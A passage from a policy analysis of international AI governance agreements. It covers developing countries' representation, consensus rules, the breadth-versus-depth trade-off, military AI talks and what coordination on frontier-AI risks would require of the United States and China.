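| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Non-binding recommendation | OECD members and other states that choose to adhere |
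| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | Political statement drawn from the OECD text | G20 members |
| Council of Europe drafting group, 2022–2024 | Treaty negotiations | 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states |
| Global Partnership on AI, Ministerial Declaration, 2022 | Political statement | The partnership's members |
| G7 Ministers' Statement, 2023 | Political statement | G7 members |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Political statement | Governments that Britain invited |
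| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Political statement | Governments that South Korea and Britain invited |

The advisory body generally counted a country as a member of an initiative if its government had endorsed the initiative's text. For the Council of Europe, it counted countries that had participated in the drafting group. It did not count a country just because the EU or the African Union had taken part, and it left out initiatives confined to one region.

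Between the two extremes, 21 countries belonged to one initiative, 23 to two, 10 to three, 7 to four, 5 to five and 2 to six. The 14 countries in five or more initiatives held 86 of the 211 memberships, or about two-fifths.

The regional differences were large. The table uses the UN's regional groups. The "Others" in the Western group include Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and the advisory body also includes the United States in its totals for this group.

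| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 61% |

### Problems with the count

The finding that only seven countries belonged to all seven initiatives follows from the choice of initiatives. One was a G7 statement, which no country outside the G7 could have joined. Without it, nine countries would have belonged to all six of the others.

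The figure of 118 is more reliable, but the sample made Europe look especially well represented. The Council of Europe's drafting group alone included 28 of the 29 countries in the Western group and 21 of the 23 in the Eastern European one. San Marino, with fewer than 40,000 people, counted as represented because it belongs to the Council of Europe, while Bangladesh, with more than 170 million, was counted as unrepresented. The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, and the International Telecommunication Union's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists it among multilateral initiatives. A regional text like this could not improve an African country's score.

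The advisory body also left out UN texts, as it acknowledged. Including either of the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI would have brought the number of countries in none of the texts it counted close to zero, because the Assembly adopted both by consensus. But that figure would be just as misleading in the other direction, since a government can let a resolution pass without having influenced its wording.

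Another weakness is that the count gave every membership equal weight, so a government that spent two years negotiating a treaty scored the same as one that welcomed the G20 principles at a single summit. The count also gave every country equal weight, although the governments at Bletchley alone represented most of the world's people. Not all of the 118 were developing countries. The World Bank classifies Barbados, for instance, as a high-income country.

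Later accounts have often dropped these limits. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (October 2025) still described the seven countries as parties to all the current significant global initiatives. By then the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign the Paris statement, so if that text counts as significant, at most five of the seven were parties to every such initiative.

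### Adding Paris and New Delhi

The advisory body did not name the 118 countries, so its figures allow only an upper limit on how many are still left out, not an exact recount. The seven initiatives it counted covered 75 countries, including Nigeria and South Africa. As of 31 May 2026, 90 states had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but those two had not. At most 73 of the 90 could therefore have come from the original 75, so at least 17 must have been new, assuming that all 90 are UN members. That leaves at most 101 countries outside every initiative.

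The true number is probably lower, because this limit assumes that all 73 of the others endorsed the New Delhi text. Bangladesh, Guatemala and Iran are among the newcomers. The Paris statement may reduce the number further, but all 57 of its states could be among the 75, so its size alone does not change the limit.

Even a large fall would be little evidence of influence over frontier AI, since the New Delhi text does not mention frontier risk and places almost no demands on its members. Critics also often combine four complaints that cannot be distinguished by counting signatures: that governments were not invited, that they were invited but did not draft the text, that they lacked the staff or expertise to participate effectively, and that the agenda left out their priorities.

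### Invitations

A country may be missing from an initiative because nobody invited it, it declined, or it never applied to join an arrangement open to it. The OECD principles, for example, have adherents outside the OECD, including Egypt. The complaint that developing countries were not invited is therefore strongest where the organisers controlled entry. Britain chose the guests at Bletchley, and none of the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention was African.

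Some organisers have accepted that their membership was too narrow. According to the ITU, the Global Partnership on AI called in 2024, under India's chairmanship, for "pursuing a diverse membership, with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". The advisory body was fairly forgiving of the early years, when governments were still experimenting and competing over standards. But it doubted that opening existing texts to new supporters would widen representation fast enough to keep up with the spread of AI.

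### Drafting

A government that joins a finished text can accept or refuse it but usually cannot change it. Developing countries had more influence over the Paris summit than their share of the signatures suggests. ITU credits India and the African Union with an active role in shaping the summit's outcomes. But it also judges that a small number of countries dominate agenda-setting and that more than 100 have "no meaningful voice" in AI governance. That number is close to the advisory body's, although a meaningful voice is much harder to measure than a signature.

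Developing countries have had leading roles elsewhere. India hosted the New Delhi summit, Costa Rica helped lead the talks on the UN's two AI bodies, and El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue. The complaint about drafting therefore applies much better to the OECD, G7 and Council of Europe texts than to the UN process.

Governments can influence the text of an agreement more easily than the technology itself. Alicia Todd, the head of ParlAmericas, a network of parliaments in the Americas, told a conference in Jamaica that people everywhere were already getting access to AI. She said the divide was about "influence on how these technologies are going to be developed, deployed and governed", according to the Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026). Helping to draft a summit text does not give a government that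 kind of influence over a company in California.

### Staff and expertise

An invitation helps a government less if it has nobody to send, or nobody at home who can act on what the delegates learn. ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, finds in a policy brief that Caribbean governments take an active part in global AI discussions but still have gaps in governance at home.

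Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. These teams detect and contain cyberattacks and help restore damaged systems. Gill attributed the figures to the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. With more than 80 high-income countries and about 25 low-income ones, that averages roughly six teams per high-income country and one team for every four low-income countries.

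Part of this gap may reflect differences in business as well as government. *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (SecurityBrief UK, 2026) reports that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the profession's global association, has more than 820 member teams, including corporate teams such as Google's and Airbus's. If the 500 also include company teams, rich countries have more of them partly because they have more large companies. The comparison also omits middle-income countries, which include most developing countries.

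Figures for Africa avoid the first of these problems because they count countries rather than teams. In 2024, only five of 22 countries in Western and Central Africa and ten of 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa had at least one working team, according to the World Bank (2025). Many of the other 33 governments would have no specialist body ready to receive a warning about a dangerous model.

Costa Rica's experience shows that having a response team is not enough either. In 2022 criminals attacked its public institutions with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The country already had a national strategy, a responsible ministry and a response team, and an audit had identified the ministry that later failed. But it lacked enough money, an operational plan and an enforceable reporting duty. The response across ten institutions cost roughly 14 times their combined cybersecurity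 spending the year before. These findings come from the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026).

The number of cybersecurity staff is only a rough measure of the expertise needed to negotiate AI agreements. A diplomat can argue for incident reporting without knowing how to contain an intrusion, and Costa Rica helped lead the UN talks three years after the attack. The figures better indicate whether a country could use an agreement's benefits, such as test results and early warnings, than whether it could help negotiate one.

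Small countries can save some effort by working together. Andrew Wheatley, Jamaica's minister for science and technology, argued in September 2026 that one coordinated position from CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, would carry much more weight than 15 states speaking separately. He wanted to base that position on the UNESCO Recommendation, which every CARICOM member had already adopted. A shared position would let a few specialists serve several governments, although those governments would first have to agree on it.

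### Priorities

A government can also attend talks, speak and sign, even if the agreement doesn't address its own problems. The advisory body listed subjects that mattered to particular regions but that the main initiatives had largely neglected: the data used to train AI, access to computing power, capacity-building, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. In its survey of experts, respondents from the Western group perceived AI's risks differently from the others.

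More recently, in written submissions to the UN's consultation before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, IT-Online reports.

The consultation form, reproduced in a submission by the OECD (2026), let respondents choose up to four of the seven subjects in resolution 79/325, so a government could select both capacity-building and safety. The ranking therefore does not mean that governments thought safety unimportant. It also combines all governments' answers, so it cannot show how far developing countries differed from rich ones. It does show that a forum that answers to governments will probably give more time to capacity-building than one that companies and researchers design.

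Some priorities concern how well AI works in a particular place. Wheatley complained that many speech systems do not properly recognise Caribbean English and Creole languages. Brookings' *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies* warns that Caribbean countries could become dependent on foreign systems that do not reflect their priorities. An emergency service that cannot understand a caller is a safety problem, but it would not cross the kind of capability threshold that ministers discussed in Seoul.

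Since 2025 the international agenda has moved towards these concerns. The Paris and New Delhi summits focused on access and economic use, and both subjects were central in Geneva. The complaint about priorities is now much weaker as a criticism of the agenda as a whole, but it is still fair for agreements devoted to frontier risk.

### What developing countries have asked for

The requests are fairly consistent across groups. When the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025, the Group of 77 and China pressed for robust capacity-building and meaningful participation. A month earlier, at their Rio de Janeiro summit, the leaders of BRICS, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had issued a statement calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, wider access to the technology and respect for national sovereignty. China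 has another reason to support such requests, because its companies can supply the technology that other members want.

The African Union has developed its own policies, including the continental strategy, alongside its work in Paris. In 2024, its development agency also published white papers on regulating and adopting AI responsibly and on the future of work in Africa. Their subjects suggest that the Union is interested in regulating AI as well as gaining access to it.

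Small states made a similar case at the General Assembly in September 2026. Geoffrey Hanley, acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, said developing countries must not be confined to consuming technologies that others design and govern, according to SKN Pulse's *The Next Great Divide Must Not Be Digital* (2026). His definition of access included computing power, data, research, skills, energy, cybersecurity and investment as well as an internet connection. His country, like Barbados, has a high income per person but is too small to develop or regulate advanced AI alone, so income does not fully show which countries lack influence.

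At the Bridgetown summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, demanded both access to AI and control over it. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), she said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reports that she called for immediate investment in local infrastructure, more varied data and training for workers. She also objected to a few companies profiting from people's personal data.

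Mottley also wanted regulation. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, she said the horse had "already bolted" and argued that checking the concentration of power would require governments willing to pass laws. Her position doesn't fit easily with the common view that developing countries want technology while rich ones want safety.

Other participants in Bridgetown also urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control, and proposed that governments, businesses and charities pay for shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most advanced AI. Such a pool would be far too small to train a frontier model, but it could let researchers in the region adapt an openly available model to local languages and test whether its safeguards work in those languages.

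By the Geneva meeting in July 2026, more than 20 member states had already nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, according to The Peoples Tribune's *UN warns AI divide could become development, security and sovereignty gap*. The meeting's co-chairs wanted countries to move beyond access to AI and build the capacity to develop, shape and govern it, according to CADE's description of the summary.

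### Should the UN leave frontier risk to others?

There is a reasonable case for having states with frontier developers manage frontier risk while the UN concentrates on access, where most of its members have more to gain. The United States and China have most of the computing power and most of the leading developers, so their governments can inspect a model or order a company to stop, which the government of Barbados, for example, cannot do. A small group can also share sensitive test results more safely and reach agreement sooner.

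The economics of AI support part of this argument. Developing countries can benefit from AI without building the largest general-purpose models, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), though they must adapt imported tools to local languages, institutions and data. Philipp Grabensee, a speaker at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #3 Cyberdefense and AI in Developing Economies*, went further and argued that developing countries should concentrate on deals with major powers for access to large language models. A government with few specialists might well gain more from a good supply agreement than from years of talks about thresholds.

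But the risks can travel anywhere, as Gill pointed out, even though only a few places develop the models. An attacker who uses a frontier model to find weaknesses in hospital computers may prefer a country that has no response team. Attacks can also spread quickly. In 2025, criminals who had broken into one machine took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second, and 27 seconds in the fastest case, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike that Cyprus Mail cites. A government that learns of a new danger only after the developers' governments have finished discussing it may learn too late to respond.

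Most decision-makers without access to the strongest AI models also lack the data, tools or networks to prepare for the next crisis, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Another speaker at Grabensee's session, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, warned that the gap in AI capacity could therefore become a gap in security. A deal that provided access but no test results or help with defence could widen the security gap, because countries would come to rely on systems they could not check.

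The advisory body argued that small groups can undermine their own aims of compatible rules and global safety by leaving countries out of the conversations where governments set the agenda and build relationships. It also thought that any firm prohibition on AI, comparable to the ban on human cloning, would be enforceable only with worldwide support and monitoring. This is convincing for a prohibition that developers could escape by moving abroad, but less so for a rule about today's largest models, since very few countries have the computing power to train them.

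The advisory body also wanted the UN to deal with risks, not only access. It proposed a policy dialogue twice a year, with one meeting focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. Governments would also have used the dialogue to share information voluntarily about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The General Assembly instead created a single two-day meeting each year to cover both opportunities and risks.

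The harm to other countries gives them a strong claim to warnings, test results and help with defence, and to a say in which risks are too serious to accept. But all 193 UN members need not negotiate the details of every test. Gill described the framework proposed in Bridgetown as a structure within which countries could build their own AI safety bodies, not a treaty or regulation. That would leave direct control over developers with the governments that already have it, while giving other governments people who could question developers' claims and act on warnings.

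## Why scope and membership differ

No single agreement has satisfied both developing countries and the governments with frontier developers, so governments have made many narrower ones.

| Agreement | Who convened it | Who could join | Who joined, and by when | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | OECD | OECD members and other states that adhere | 47 adherents, May 2024 | All AI systems | Nothing binding |
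| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | UNESCO | UNESCO members | 193 states by the usual count, November 2021 | Ethics of AI | Nothing binding |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Japan, for the G7 | Other governments, through the Friends Group | The G7; 66 countries and regions in the Friends Group, March 2026 | The most advanced AI | 11 voluntary actions for developers |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | United Kingdom | Invited governments | 28 countries and the EU, November 2023 | Frontier AI | Joint research and another meeting; no duties |
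| General Assembly texts, 2024 | UN members, led by the United States and China on one resolution each | All 193 UN members | Consensus, March to September 2024 | Civilian AI and access to it | Recommendations only |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Invited governments | 27 countries and the EU, May 2024 | Frontier AI, innovation and inclusion | Work on capability thresholds; no duties |
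| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | AI companies | 16 companies, May 2024 | Severe risks of frontier models | Safety frameworks, with thresholds that each company sets |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Governments behind the Seoul Statement of Intent | Selected partners | Nine countries and the EU, November 2024 | Testing methods | Joint exercises; no power over releases |
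| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Council of Europe | Members and negotiating states; others with every party's consent | 21 signatories and two ratifications, 26 November 2026 | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law; not defence | Binding duties once in force |
| Paris statement, 2025 | France and India | Summit participants | 57 states, the EU, the African Union and other bodies, February 2025 | Inclusion, sustainability and growth | Nothing binding |
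| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Consensus, August 2025; 163 delegations in Geneva, July 2026 | Non-military AI | Reports and yearly talks; no duties |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | United States | Partner states | 24 signatories, June 2026 | AI supply chains | Nothing binding |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | India | Governments, including after the summit | 90 states, the EU and one UN agency, 31 May 2026 | Access to AI and its uses | Nothing binding |
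| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | China | States that sign the founding agreement | 29 countries, July 2026 | Sharing and governing AI | Setting up an organisation |
| US–China talks, 2026 | The two governments | Only those two | Both, September 2026 | AI risks and incidents; military decisions, in the American account | A dialogue and a promised incident channel |
| Call for Control, 2026 | Finland and Norway | Governments that endorse it | 32 states and the European Commission, late November 2026 | Frontier AI | Nothing binding |
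| Paris Call, 2026 | France | Governments, companies and civil society | Six states and ten companies, or nine of each, November 2026 | Frontier AI | Promises on testing and shutdown; no penalties |
| Bridgetown summit, 2026 | UN and Barbados | Summit participants | No text to sign, November 2026 | Civilian AI risks and capacity | Nothing; it proposed a framework within a year |

The agreements with the most members require little or nothing on frontier AI, but some with few members also require little. Five causes explain most of this pattern: the convenor's purpose, the decision rule, bargains over which subjects to cover, rivalry between major powers, and exclusions.

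### The convenor's purpose and power to invite

A convenor that sets up a new meeting can choose both the subject and who attends, but it has to organise everything from scratch. Working through an existing body saves that effort, but the convenor must then accept the body's members and their expectations.

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, describe both routes in climate policy. The United States under George W. Bush created a six-country partnership on clean technology, none of whose members had accepted strict targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The G8 took up climate change more easily because it already existed and was always looking for subjects to discuss. On AI, the Bletchley summit was likewise a new forum, while the G7 was an existing one that took up the subject.

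The UN has the least freedom because it cannot leave out a member state. This constraint is enough to explain the Geneva Dialogue's broad programme, even if nobody wanted to give safety less attention.

But a convenor has limited control over who endorses a text and what it says. Finland and Norway chose frontier AI as their subject and could approach any government, yet neither the United States nor China endorsed their call. The ministers' statement at Seoul covered frontier risk in more detail than any other summit text, although the host had wanted a wider agenda. The convenor's purpose is therefore a better guide to a text's subject than to its level of detail.

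### Consensus, votes and open signature

Under consensus, any participant can block a text. In a vote, a majority can adopt it, though General Assembly resolutions on AI are not binding. When a finished text is opened for signature, nobody can block it, and governments that dislike it do not sign.

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July 2026 that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). The Assembly had adopted several AI texts by consensus, but none required much of states. Chatham House warns that seeking consensus at the UN can reduce a text to the "lowest common denominator", meaning whatever the least willing member will accept.

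Five hypothetical states, A to E, are negotiating an AI agreement, which can be anywhere from 0 (least demanding) to 10 (most demanding). Each state has a highest level it will accept. Under consensus, the agreement's level equals the lowest of those five levels.

| Invented case | A | B | C | D | E | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | 6 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D and E receive capacity funding | 6 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
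| The others then leave out B | 6 | Absent | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

D and E are developing countries that lack the staff to carry out demanding rules. Funding removes that obstacle, but the agreement's depth rises only to 3, because B will go no further. Without B, the depth doubles to 6. But B is home to the developers whose frontier models worried the other four, and the deeper agreement no longer covers them.

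A majority vote would change the result. At the start, three of the five states would accept level 3, and after the funding, four would accept level 6. But B would lose the second vote, and if it could ignore that vote, the others would be little better off than if they had left B out.

### Bargains that add subjects

The funding in the example is a side-payment, something a reluctant government receives in return for agreeing. According to Keohane and Victor, at the Kyoto talks Russia and nearly all developing countries would not agree to limit emissions without payments through schemes such as the Clean Development Mechanism, which channels investment into low-emission projects in developing countries.

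AI texts often contain a weaker form of the same bargain. Organisers add capacity-building to a text about safety, or safety to a text about development, to give more governments a reason to support it. But most of these texts include no money, so a sentence on capacity-building may persuade a government to sign without giving it the staff to carry out stricter rules. In the example, D and E might join and still accept only level 2. Bridgetown's proposed fund of about $3 billion would come closer to a real side-payment if it received contributions.

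The climate comparison is also imperfect. Paying developing countries to cut their emissions helps directly, but most of these countries have no frontier AI developer to restrain. Money for AI capacity would instead buy better testing, incident reporting and wider support for the rules, which are useful but would not make an American or Chinese company hold back a model.

Adding a subject to an agreement can also make countries unwilling to join, as the United States' refusal to sign in Paris and its return in New Delhi suggest. That dispute was over which subjects the agreement covered, not how much it required of its members.

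Middle powers also worry about losing access to frontier technology, according to Chatham House. A powerful supplier can therefore use that access to win support for safety rules or for itself against a rival.

### Rivalry between the major powers

Chatham House argues that enforceable agreements are currently politically untenable for both the United States and China, for different reasons. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it has no incentive to let an international agreement constrain them. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or training processes. These reasons help explain why the dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 includes no limits on models and no inspections. Because of that dialogue, Chatham House's description of global discussions as at a standstill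 is too strong.

Rivalry also leads to more agreements. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a government dissatisfied with one body can look for a better one or create its own. President Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. China and the United States each led a General Assembly resolution the following year, and each has since started its own group of partner countries. Chatham House calls the American approach behind Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities", because partners exchange economic benefits and do not have to share political values.

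Technical standards have become another area of competition, since whoever writes the tests for AI models helps decide what counts as a safe model. Stokel-Walker reports that a state-backed Chinese academy leads the effort to turn a 2025 International Telecommunication Union standard into a working system for testing foundation models. China does not belong to the Network of AI safety institutes, so two groups are now developing tests for similar models.

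Kerry and colleagues expected the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and agreement on less in broader groups. The Network's joint exercises fit this expectation fairly well. But the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which suggests that rivalry limits what they will promise more than which texts they will endorse.

### Exclusions and military AI

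Negotiators can also make agreement easier by leaving out the subject that divides them. Suppose that state B in the invented example accepts only level 3 because it fears inspections of its armed forces. If the others exempt military uses and B then accepts level 5, the agreement covers less, but its depth rises from 3 to 5 once D and E have their funding.

Military AI is the most common exclusion. Governments want to keep their weapons and intelligence methods secret, and testing or incident reporting could expose both. Some organisations, such as the Council of Europe, also have no authority over defence.

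Besides the direct talks that led to the Shenzhen understanding, governments discuss military AI mainly in three places. One is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in February 2023. As at the civilian summits, the hosts invite governments to agree on non-binding texts. China supported the text from the first summit but not the one from the second, held in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the outcome. The United States and China did not.

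The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit. The declaration lists practices that include legal reviews, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It does not ban any type of weapon, which made it easier for countries with advanced armed forces to endorse.

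The third place is Geneva, where governments negotiate on autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Before a review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

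The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The target for finishing this work is therefore 2028. A month earlier, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

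The General Assembly and the Geneva talks provide the best evidence in the AI field for the effect of a decision rule, because they dealt with the same subject and involved many of the same governments. The majority could proceed in the Assembly, while a few military powers could hold it back in Geneva. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready for a separate process outside the convention. Governments took that route for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything agreed in Geneva and still leave out the countries with the most advanced systems.

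### The trade-off between breadth and depth

The choice between a landmine-style treaty and a weaker text that includes every military power illustrates a general claim in political science that agreements with more members are shallower. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measure a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. They were responding to scholars who had found that states usually keep their treaties and concluded that enforcement matters little. They compare this reasoning to judging a school orchestra by its mistakes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before if it switches to easier music, and governments likewise choose treaties that they can keep. Perfect compliance with the Bletchley Declaration would therefore be little evidence that it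 had changed what governments do.

Downs and colleagues also show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their example, two states each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 per cent survives if each state would punish cheating for two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the cuts deepen. None of the texts on frontier AI in the comparison table includes a penalty for breaking a promise, so on this theory they should be shallow, and most are.

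*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three scholars, examines membership. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their argument with an example of 11 states, numbered from the most to the least willing to reduce pollution. Members vote on a single limit for everyone. If all 11 states belong, the sixth state's preferred limit wins, but if only the five most willing belong, the third state's stricter limit does. This reasoning favours starting with a small, committed group and admitting other states as they become more willing.

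Gilligan objects that the trade-off appears only because every member must adopt the same policy. Many real treaties let members differ, as Kyoto did with its emission targets. In his five-state example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and the fifth would emit 2, a total of 6. A treaty among all five reduces the total to about 2.2, even though the fifth state cuts its emissions by only a third. If the four exclude the fifth, the total is about 3.5, because the fifth still emits 2 units and the other four cut less when they get less in return.

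This result depends on the generous assumption in Gilligan's model that no treaty takes effect if an invited state refuses, so no state can stay out and benefit from the others' efforts. If the treaty could take effect without the fifth state, that state would be slightly better off outside. The same temptation exists in AI, where a country could benefit from safer foreign models while leaving its own developers unchecked.

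In the invented AI agreement, Gilligan's objection means B could accept level 3 while the others accepted 6 or more. This works if the others would adopt their rules anyway, but not if A will accept level 6 only if B does too, which is likely when the two are rivals.

Research on trade agreements is mixed on whether breadth comes at the expense of depth. Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, propose that the world trade system promoted trade among its members less effectively as it grew. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists in the first agreement among a group of states but expect it to be absent in follow-up agreements. Most AI texts are first agreements, so on this view the trade-off should be strongest now.

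Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the idea of a trade-off between depth and participation too simple because depth has several parts, including specific obligations, monitoring, enforcement and positive incentives. The AI agreements fit this view well. The companies' promise at Seoul to give up a dangerous model is specific, but nobody monitors it. The Council of Europe convention will require regular reports, but many of its obligations are vague.

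### Cases that fit the theory badly

Frontier risk disappeared from the summits' texts as membership grew, which is consistent with the trade-off. But the hosts and their aims also changed, so the growth in membership may not be the cause.

The Seoul summit offers a better comparison because it produced two government texts. The ministers' statement, backed by 27 countries, went further on frontier risk than the leaders' declaration, backed by ten, so the larger group did not produce the weaker text. However, China, the major power most likely to object, joined neither, so the larger group did not need its agreement.

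The talks between the United States and China are a harder case, because the two states have promised each other very little. Thompson and Verdier explain in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that two states can tailor an agreement to their own costs, whereas a multilateral agreement offers everyone the same terms. But under consensus, as in the invented example, depth depends on the least willing member and not on the number of members. Two states that accept only levels 2 and 3 will reach the same depth as 50 states whose least willing member accepts 2. People who argue for small groups usually assume that the members are willing.

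Small groups also work best when members can watch one another. Keohane and Victor cite the treaty on North Pacific fur seals, under which a few countries could monitor and enforce the rules fairly easily. A government finds it much harder to see what a foreign company is training in a private data centre. China and the United States gain little of this advantage from being a group of two as long as China refuses outside access to its models' weights and the United States resists international limits.

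The Council of Europe convention also fits badly, but for a different reason. It is legally binding without being especially deep, because its exceptions are wide and each party has a choice over how it deals with private companies. That choice resembles Gilligan's solution, since members can adopt different policies under one treaty, but a party may choose measures close to what it already does. The companies' Seoul commitments offer similar flexibility and have the same weakness, because each company sets its own threshold.

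### Why no single body has taken over

Keohane and Victor expect a regime complex, rather than one comprehensive system, when powerful states' interests differ. They place it midway between a single integrated institution and a collection of unconnected ones. They give three explanations for the climate regime complex, and all three apply to AI.

The functional explanation for these differences is that one label can cover many different problems. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons requires secrecy and specialists, training officials in a hundred countries requires money, and letting citizens contest automated decisions requires legislation. A single body would struggle to do all three well.

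The strategic explanation is that some groups are clubs, whose members protect benefits they would rather not share. A Pax Silica partner hoping for easier access to American technology has little reason to open the group to every UN member. The last explanation, an organisational one, is that governments that act early build institutions to suit themselves and then resist changing them because change takes money and effort. For example, the EU uses its existing AI Act to carry out the Council of Europe convention.

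A comprehensive regime would need nearly all the most powerful states to want similar things across the whole field. Almost every state joined a climate treaty, but AI has no equivalent. Keohane and Victor still judged the Kyoto Protocol, which grew out of that treaty, largely symbolic because it placed no obligations on developing countries and the United States never ratified it. Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, said in July 2026 that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Instead, he expected countries to apply their national rules abroad and companies to apply their policies to users wherever they live.

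## What the differences mean for coordination on frontier risks

Almost any group of countries can study the risks of frontier AI together, but checking whether the main developers are keeping to a limit requires an agreement that includes the United States and China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes governments that pursue the same goal independently, as the ministers at Seoul planned to do, from those that do the work together, as the American and British institutes did in their joint tests. Coordination in the broad sense includes both.

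### Five tasks and the states each needs

| Task | States that must take part | Closest arrangement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | No particular state | International AI Safety Report; Scientific Panel | Reliable access to developers' data |
| Testing of models | States with frontier developers | The Network | China, and a right to test before release |
| Incident reporting | Developers' home states to require reports; all states to receive them | Paris Call | A shared definition, a deadline and a named recipient |
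| Agreed capability thresholds | Every state with a developer near the threshold | Seoul Ministerial Statement | The thresholds, and a rule for what follows when a model crosses one |
| Verification | The United States and China at least | None in operation | Proven methods and consent to inspection |

Scientific assessment is the easiest of these because no government can stop it by staying away. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report and voted against the Scientific Panel, but both still published their findings. Getting evidence for these assessments is harder than recruiting members. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*.

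Testing depends more on membership. The Network can examine a Chinese model that anyone can download, but not one that a Chinese company is still training. Some members also work more closely in smaller groups. In autumn 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which they will explore coordinated evaluations, according to a statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. They plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Close allies can share more this way, but Kenya, which helped found the Network, is not in the Five Eyes.

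An agreement on thresholds can fail if a single state stays out. If American companies had to stop at a given level of capability and Chinese ones did not, the United States would probably not enforce the limit for long. Verification is even more vulnerable to a missing state, because the United States and China have so much of the world's AI computing power that a hundred other governments could not make up for the absence of either.

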